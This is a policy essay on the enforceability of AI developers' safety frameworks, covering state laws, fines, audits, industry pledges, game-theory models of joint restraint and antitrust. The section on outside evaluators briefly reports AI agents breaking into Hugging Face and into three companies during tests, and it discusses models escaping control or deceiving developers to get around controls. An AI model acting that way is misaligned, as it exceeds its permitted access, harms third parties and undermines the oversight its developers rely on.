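In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The two sides had already been arguing about what the framework meant. Under SB 53, a court could settle the argument, so OpenAI's interpretation wouldn't be final. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and there is no sign that he has done so. As Gallagher notes, no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a company releases a model.

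Companies have also kept their more ambitious promises out of the law's reach by publishing separate frameworks for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI followed with a separate framework for regulators in May.

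In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The promise was part of a voluntary policy, so SB 53's rule about publishing reasons for changes probably didn't apply, but Anthropic published its reasons anyway. Even if the promise had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, the company could have removed it in the same way.

A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the heavy lobbying against the Illinois law. A company might act this way because it wants to be bound and a law would also bind its competitors, or because it knows it could write an undemanding framework.

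### How large the fines are

OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter is about $73 million a day. A company with that revenue takes in enough to pay the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation in about 20 minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation in about an hour.

A delay wouldn't cost the company all of its sales, because customers would keep using the older models. But if holding back a new model for six weeks lost it just 1 per cent of its sales, the delay would cost about $31 million, roughly 30 times the fine. In the basic example, waiting cost 30, the fine was 1 and the company broke its promise. The fine had to rise to 36 before the company would wait. If the real company's reputation and chance of getting caught were in proportion to those in the example, the fine would have to be about $36 million to make it wait.

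California's limit on fines applies to each violation, and prosecutors might be able to count several violations in a single release. A court's finding could also hurt the company more than the fine, because customers and journalists would know clearly whether the company broke its word.

The European fines are much larger. The maximum is three per cent of a year's turnover, or about 11 days of sales. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If a company had an even chance of receiving the maximum fine for not waiting six weeks, it would wait as long as the delay cost less than about 13 per cent of its sales over that period.

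This overstates the effect on fast-growing companies, because the Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover. If a company's sales have tripled since then, the maximum is less than four days of its current sales. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires a finding that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission may well choose a fine below the maximum. The same limit applies to a company that fails to provide information the Commission has requested, so a company wouldn't lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a serious violation.

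### When a broken promise counts as deception

Companies must also obey general laws against misleading customers and investors. Suppose a company advertises that its filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests when its own tests show they stop 60 per cent. The advertisement is false when the company publishes it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can treat such a claim as deceptive if it would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them.

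A promise is harder to attack because it concerns the future. If a company promises in 2026 to hold back any model without good filters and then releases one in 2028, it may still have been honest about its plans in 2026. If it never meant to keep the promise, it may have committed fraud, but someone has to prove what it intended when it made the promise. The later breach isn't enough proof, though a 2026 email calling the promise a public relations exercise might be.

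Deception law is therefore badly suited to time inconsistency, which can undermine even a sincere promise. In the basic example, a deception claim might succeed against a company that was bluffing because waiting would cost it more than 50, but it would probably fail against a company that meant to wait and changed its mind once it had the benefits. The claim would be weaker still if the framework said that the company may revise it.

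The law is more useful when a company keeps publishing a promise it has already decided to ignore. If managers decided last month to accept 80 per cent, a framework that still promises 95 per cent is misleading today. Companies can avoid this legal risk by openly withdrawing the promise, which at least tells people they can no longer rely on it.

The FTC has sometimes objected when a company rewrote its promises. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It later rented some of that information to marketers and changed its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC argued that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information that customers had provided under the old one.

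The parallel with AI safety is limited. Gateway's customers had already handed over something that the old promise protected, whereas a weaker safety framework usually applies to a new model. The closest case would be a business that bought a year's service because of a safety promise, which the developer then dropped in the second month. But most people at risk from a dangerous model have bought nothing from its developer.

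Investors have stronger legal tools. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. After a crash in 2018, the company assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it knew of a safety problem with the flight-control software. This claim was easier to challenge than a promise about a future aircraft because the 737 MAX was already in service.

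Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, who could sue if its share filing contained an important false statement. Suing over later promises would be harder, because American law gives listed companies some protection for statements about the future that come with proper warnings. Investors also have to show a loss, which would be hard if a company's shares rose when it dropped a promise to pause.

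SB 53 fills part of this gap. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even if no one can prove that a customer or investor lost money. The ban isn't limited to statements in the framework the law requires, so it could cover a false claim in a voluntary policy. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which will protect most sincere promises that a company later abandons. Wilson Sonsini points out that California, unlike New York and Illinois, didn't expressly rule out private lawsuits, so plaintiffs may try to use SB 53 in their own cases.

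### What outside evaluators can see

A court or regulator can enforce a framework only if it learns that the company has broken it. Developers already let some outsiders test their models, and Anthropic has an outside party check every year whether it followed its policy's main procedures, according to Williams and Freund. But the company decides how much the outsiders see.

Outsiders who test the public version of a model may learn little about how the company uses it internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning by Alan Chan of GovAI that companies often run their newest models internally without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on their public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. A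 developer may have a good reason to run a model this way, since filters can hide what it can do. But a report on the filtered version then doesn't cover one of the more dangerous ways the company uses the model.

The state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public can't see it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a model escaping control or a thief stealing its weights counts as one only if someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. No such harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. So a company whose model broke into another business might not have to report the break-in.

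Illinois will give auditors much better access from 2028. A company must show its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor must report any important breaches and assess whether the staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

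The company chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict of interest matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois could adopt similar rules for AI audits, although the risk from a model is much harder to measure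 than a factory's pollution.

Good auditors may also be scarce. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

Gallagher's more basic objection is that an audit achieves little if the framework requires little. Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework is easy to comply with. Financial auditors avoid this problem by checking a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write. An audit can't strengthen a weak framework, but it's still worth having because it could reveal that a company doesn't do even the little it promised.

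None of the three state laws lets an auditor stop a release. The Illinois audit is annual, so the report may arrive months after customers have started using a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless someone also makes the company fix what they find (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

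Evaluators could at least learn about problems earlier if they worked inside the company. Amodei has proposed giving them access similar to an employee's so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could see a weak test result before managers decided how to respond, which would make it harder for the managers to claim later that they had lowered the standard for some other reason.

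### A standards body for AI

The leading companies have also discussed having someone else set and run the tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting summarised by Rubio-Licht.

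If such a body wrote the thresholds and ran the tests, it could keep a company from lowering its own standard the day before a launch, which the state laws don't do. It could also replace a bad test for every company at once, instead of leaving each one to decide whether its own test was too strict.

But FINRA gets its power from the law. A federal regulator supervises it, and American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can put them out of business. An AI company that failed a voluntary body's test could leave, so such a body might achieve as little as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did in reducing pollution.

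If the companies appointed the people who ran the body and paid its bills, they could agree to weaken the tests when the tests became inconvenient. The voluntary agreement with the White House in September 2026 also included independent audits, but it didn't give the auditors power to block a release. A government could supply that power by refusing to buy models that had failed the tests, or by requiring models to pass before they are sold.

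### Access before release, and export controls

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw models, without relying on any promise from the company. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. The order lets the government see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly does not require a licence.

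On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as a licensing system in practice.

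The withdrawal shows that a government can act within days when it has the legal power and wants to use it. It was probably also a much heavier penalty than any state fine. A company with sales of $73 million a day would lose about $140 million if its sales fell by a tenth for 19 days. The possibility of another withdrawal gives every developer a strong reason to fix weaknesses in its safeguards before officials learn of them.

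But it is what Kydland and Prescott call discretion rather than a rule, so it does little to make a particular promise credible. Nobody had to show that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that keeps every promise could face the same treatment, while officials might ignore a broken promise if the risk doesn't interest them. Developers can't easily find out what officials are looking for. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

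### Governments change their minds too

A government can announce a strict law to make companies invest in safety, then find that enforcing it is unpopular or expensive. A large fine or a ban, for instance, could send investment to another country. A company that expects officials not to enforce the law will prepare less carefully.

AI laws have already been weakened before taking effect. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, to bring them closer to California's. New York also dropped an outside audit requirement after heavy industry lobbying. A draft of California's law, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final version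 requires none.

These changes look more like ordinary political bargaining than time inconsistency, because lawmakers made them before companies had to comply. There are reasons to keep fines similar across states and to delay audit requirements until there are enough auditors. Still, a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards could reasonably expect more such changes.

Congress could also override the state laws altogether. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it didn't propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Illinois still passed its law, by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If the Pentagon insisted on a term that a company's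 framework ruled out, the contract could take precedence.

A law is nevertheless harder to rewrite than a company's framework. New York's amendment took more than eleven weeks from its introduction in January 2026 to the governor's signature in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both chambers had to vote on it, and opponents could read the text and object before it passed. By contrast, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the change took effect the day the company announced it.

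## Promises that depend on what rivals do

If a law covers every developer, none of them has to worry about being the only one to hold back a model. Without such a law, a company that holds back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and may protect nobody if the rival's model is just as dangerous. The company may sincerely want to wait, but only if its rivals do too. It can then make a conditional promise to hold back its model if they hold back theirs.

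### When a conditional promise works

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model whose safeguards are late. Each can wait for the safeguards or race ahead. The payoffs below are hypothetical, and A's are listed first.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each company does best if both wait, perhaps because an accident at either one would bring a crackdown on both. But waiting alone is the worst outcome, so a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Economists call this an assurance game.

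Now suppose that racing alone is worth 14 instead of 8, because the winner would take most of the market.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies still prefer waiting together to racing together. But if B waits, A gets 14 by racing and 10 by waiting, and if B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by waiting. Each company therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

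In the assurance game, a conditional promise works without the threat of a penalty, because neither company gains by breaking its word once it believes the other will keep its own. But that belief has to be fairly strong. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so A waits only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. A false rumour that B has started a big training run could therefore end a restraint that both companies wanted.

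In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise fails. Racing is worth 4 more to A than waiting, however much A trusts B, so A would like B to believe the promise and would then break it. To deter a company from racing while the other waits, the penalty must be more than 4, or more than 8 if only half of all breaches are detected. A penalty of 5 would cut the reward for racing alone from 14 to 9, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The companies would still have to trust each other, because each would wait only if it were more than 80 per cent sure that the other would too.

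Rivals that choose each year whether to race can punish a broken promise by racing too. A company that races while its rival waits gains 4 a year until the rival notices, then loses 6 a year for ever. If the rival notices within a year, the company keeps its word as long as it values a gain next year at 0.4 or more of the same gain today. This threshold rises to 0.63 if noticing takes two years and to 0.74 if it takes three. The company that saw a one in three chance of a decisive race within the year valued next year's gain at about 0.63 of the same gain today, so a two-year delay in noticing would leave it with almost no reason to keep its promise.

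*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) points out that this sort of cooperation needs patient players, a game without an end and actions that everyone can observe, and argues that AI development lacks all three. That is too pessimistic about observation, because companies could make their actions easier to observe if they wanted to.

Anthropic's promise to match its rivals if they all adopt strong protections is a conditional promise. OpenAI's competitor clause works only downwards.

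### A model in which developers can sign up or refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies conditional promises in a model of a race. Pairs of developers work through about 100 steps towards a large prize. At each step a developer can take safety precautions, which slightly reduces its gains, or skip them and go 1.5 times as fast. Skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained.

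In the model, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on the chance of disaster. With the paper's numbers, a developer earns about 51 per step if both developers are careful. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a careless developer earns 76 against a careful rival, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 70 per cent, the careless developer earns only 46, and the race is an assurance game.

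Han and colleagues compare five strategies for a race between two developers. Before the race, each developer can offer to sign an agreement to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign.

| Strategy | Signs? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | Yes | Careful if the other signs, careless otherwise; punishes a signer that cheats |
| **Careful signer** | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
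| **Cheat** | Yes | Always careless |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | Always careless |
| **Careful loner** | No | Always careful |

Punishment slows down a developer that cheats, and it also slows the punisher somewhat. In a second version of the model, an outside institution does the punishing instead. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most, and occasionally try another at random. Han and colleagues work out how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

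Agreements matter most when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. In this range developers would earn more if all of them were careful, but without agreements or punishment they drift into carelessness. Once agreements are possible, developers who punish cheats come to dominate much of the range. They slow down anyone who signs and then cheats, and they are careless when competing with anyone who won't sign, so open risk-takers can't exploit them. Agreements improve safety most clearly where punishing others also does the punisher a lot of harm, because punishment alone works badly there. But some cheats survive there, so Han and colleagues conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish, and suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results, but they are weaker when its penalties are smaller.

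The model's other main finding is that agreements avoid over-regulation, because they leave developers who take risks openly alone when the risk is low. This finding depends on counting only the developers' own losses. At a 30 per cent chance of disaster, two careless developers earn about 54 per step and two careful ones 51, so carelessness counts as better for society in the model, though few people outside the two companies would agree if the disaster could hurt them.

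Each developer also keeps one strategy for the whole race. Those that cheat plan to do so from the beginning, and those that sign sincerely never have second thoughts or rewrite the agreement later. So the model shows how to deal with bluffing, but not with time inconsistency.

The punishments would also be difficult to copy, because an AI company has no obvious lawful way to slow down a competitor that broke its promise. Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to make developers comply, but a contract between rivals about how fast to improve their products could be illegal.

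### The statements of 12 September

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

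None of the four companies could break this promise, because they hadn't agreed what "slow" meant. A company that released one new model a month could say it would otherwise have released two. Outsiders can count releases, but they can't know what a company would otherwise have done, and they can't see most of its training.

Amodei did make one definite commitment in his essay, that Anthropic would let in embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Either company would clearly be in breach if it took on no evaluators or shut them out of important work, and the evaluators would be the first to know. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded outside evaluators.

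Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed some training since the statements, but neither said it did so because the other had agreed to wait. This shows some willingness to slow down, but not that an agreement caused the delays.

Amodei thinks companies can raise each other's standards without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for embedded evaluators, which would probably hurt a company less than losing several good researchers. A year's delay would hurt far more, and a rival that refuses to match it may attract recruits who want to work on the newest models.

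### The Joint Commitment

At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking into systems they shouldn't enter
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
3. have independent auditors assess them
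4. have an independent committee of its board review the results

The pledge reported in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* includes the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The pledge doesn't mention a common pace, and no company's duties depend on what the others do. It therefore doesn't assure a company afraid of waiting alone that others will wait too.

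A signatory that lacked an auditor or a board committee would plainly be in breach. If it had both but its model still broke into another business, people could argue about whether its controls had been "robust" enough. The internal team would usually find out first, then the auditor and the directors, and the public might never hear of it.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a company that made false claims about its audits.

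Two weeks later, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left important questions open. So far, little public evidence shows that any signatory has changed its practices because of the agreement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, which is fair as long as the companies go on to say what the audits must cover.

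### The Paris Call

On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including those of France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Canada's list had six countries and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and the declaration remains open to others. Of the six companies that had signed the Joint Commitment, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on either list.

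The most definite promise is that developers must be able to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. A company that couldn't do this would be in breach. But the declaration doesn't specify when a company must shut a model down.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company could turn an evaluator away and say the test wasn't appropriate. Under the same sentence, evaluation should also be consistent with existing practices, so a company may be able to comply without changing anything.

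The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This could matter a great deal in a country with demanding standards, but it adds little where the authorities have set none.

Officials, evaluators and staff could each detect some breaches, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to share warnings of serious incidents and to publish evaluation results in a common format. Companies need this kind of information about their rivals to make conditional promises. But the declaration only commits the signatories to "exploring" whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. A French safety group, CeSIA, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration was less than a month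 old in early December, so its lack of visible results is weak evidence against it.

### The antitrust obstacle

On 18 September, six days after the four leaders' statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law which bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to improve their products more slowly. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and seek triple damages and a court order, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

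Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers oppose the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, or object to a company slowing down alone. They accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

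The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This could discourage other companies from asking whether a safety agreement is legal.

The evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, and may not be enough to prove an illegal agreement. Competitors can generally respond to each other's public announcements as long as they decide separately, and none of the four companies had committed to a particular pace. A clearer promise would be more useful for safety but also easier to challenge in court. In an assurance game, separate public promises might be enough and would carry less legal risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would need penalties, and a contract that penalized them for improving a product too quickly would look very much like an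 illegal agreement.

Altman is probably right about much of the joint safety work. Companies that share a method for testing biological risks, for example, aren't agreeing to sell a worse product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing antitrust law leaves more room for such work than the debate about a waiver suggests. But Amodei's caution makes more sense for an agreement about the pace of development, which would directly limit competition.

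An antitrust waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies from European competition law.

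A law requiring companies to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, since each company would be following the law rather than reacting to its competitors. A standards body with legal authority could have a similar effect. But Trump opposes new federal regulation, so for now the companies must choose between vague joint statements and definite promises they make alone.

### Rivals outside the agreement

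No Chinese developer joined any of the three initiatives. Amodei wrote in September that American companies' lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. He argued that if they slowed more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep working at their current speed. The Americans would lose their lead after six months if they stopped, or after a year if they worked at half speed. The lead may last longer than that, because developers who are behind often learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped or slowed down. It could run out sooner if Chinese developers have strong models that they haven't released.

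An outsider can also change the game between the companies inside an agreement. If A and B lose customers to the outsider while they wait, waiting together might be worth 7 to each instead of 10. Racing alone is still worth 8, so their assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional promise is no longer enough. If waiting together were worth less than 4, neither would want an agreement.

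American companies could make their restraint depend on their lead, for example by promising to go slowly for as long as tests of released models show them at least four months ahead. Outsiders could check most of this, but not what either side keeps private. Each company would have to make the promise separately, or antitrust law would again be a problem.

Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China to report incidents. A hotline wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down, but governments that can't yet report accidents to each other are unlikely to trust each other's promises about training.

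### Whether the race is a coordination problem

Some people doubt that AI companies need an agreement to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is currently in the lead, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leading company could favour a general slowdown because it would keep its lead. That is a reason to let somebody else set the pace of development, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

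Dasdan takes almost the opposite view from Sacks. He argues that competition traps the companies, because racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. He also argues that restraint is much harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because restraint is difficult to verify, new developers face low barriers, and military and commercial uses overlap. On an index he calculates, advanced AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change. His reasons are more persuasive than the index, which depends heavily on how one scores each difficulty.

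There is some evidence that companies feel trapped by competition. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support for a worldwide effort. They may have been describing either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since a company in either situation fears slowing down alone.

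Sacks and Dasdan both treat slowing down as a single choice, but a delay can last a week or several years. OpenAI and Anthropic have each waited a few weeks without an agreement, which supports Sacks's view for short delays. The loss from waiting alone grows with every month, and a company that would wait six weeks alone might wait six months only if its rivals did. It might race rather than wait two years, even if they all promised to wait.

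Whether a company accepts inspection could help outsiders tell if it really wants joint restraint. In both games, each company would be better off under an agreement that made everyone wait, so it should be willing to accept inspectors and penalties if its rivals do. A company that praises joint restraint but refuses both may prefer to race, though it may also have good reason to distrust the inspectors. Anthropic has let evaluators in and OpenAI has said it will, but neither has yet agreed to a penalty for going too fast.
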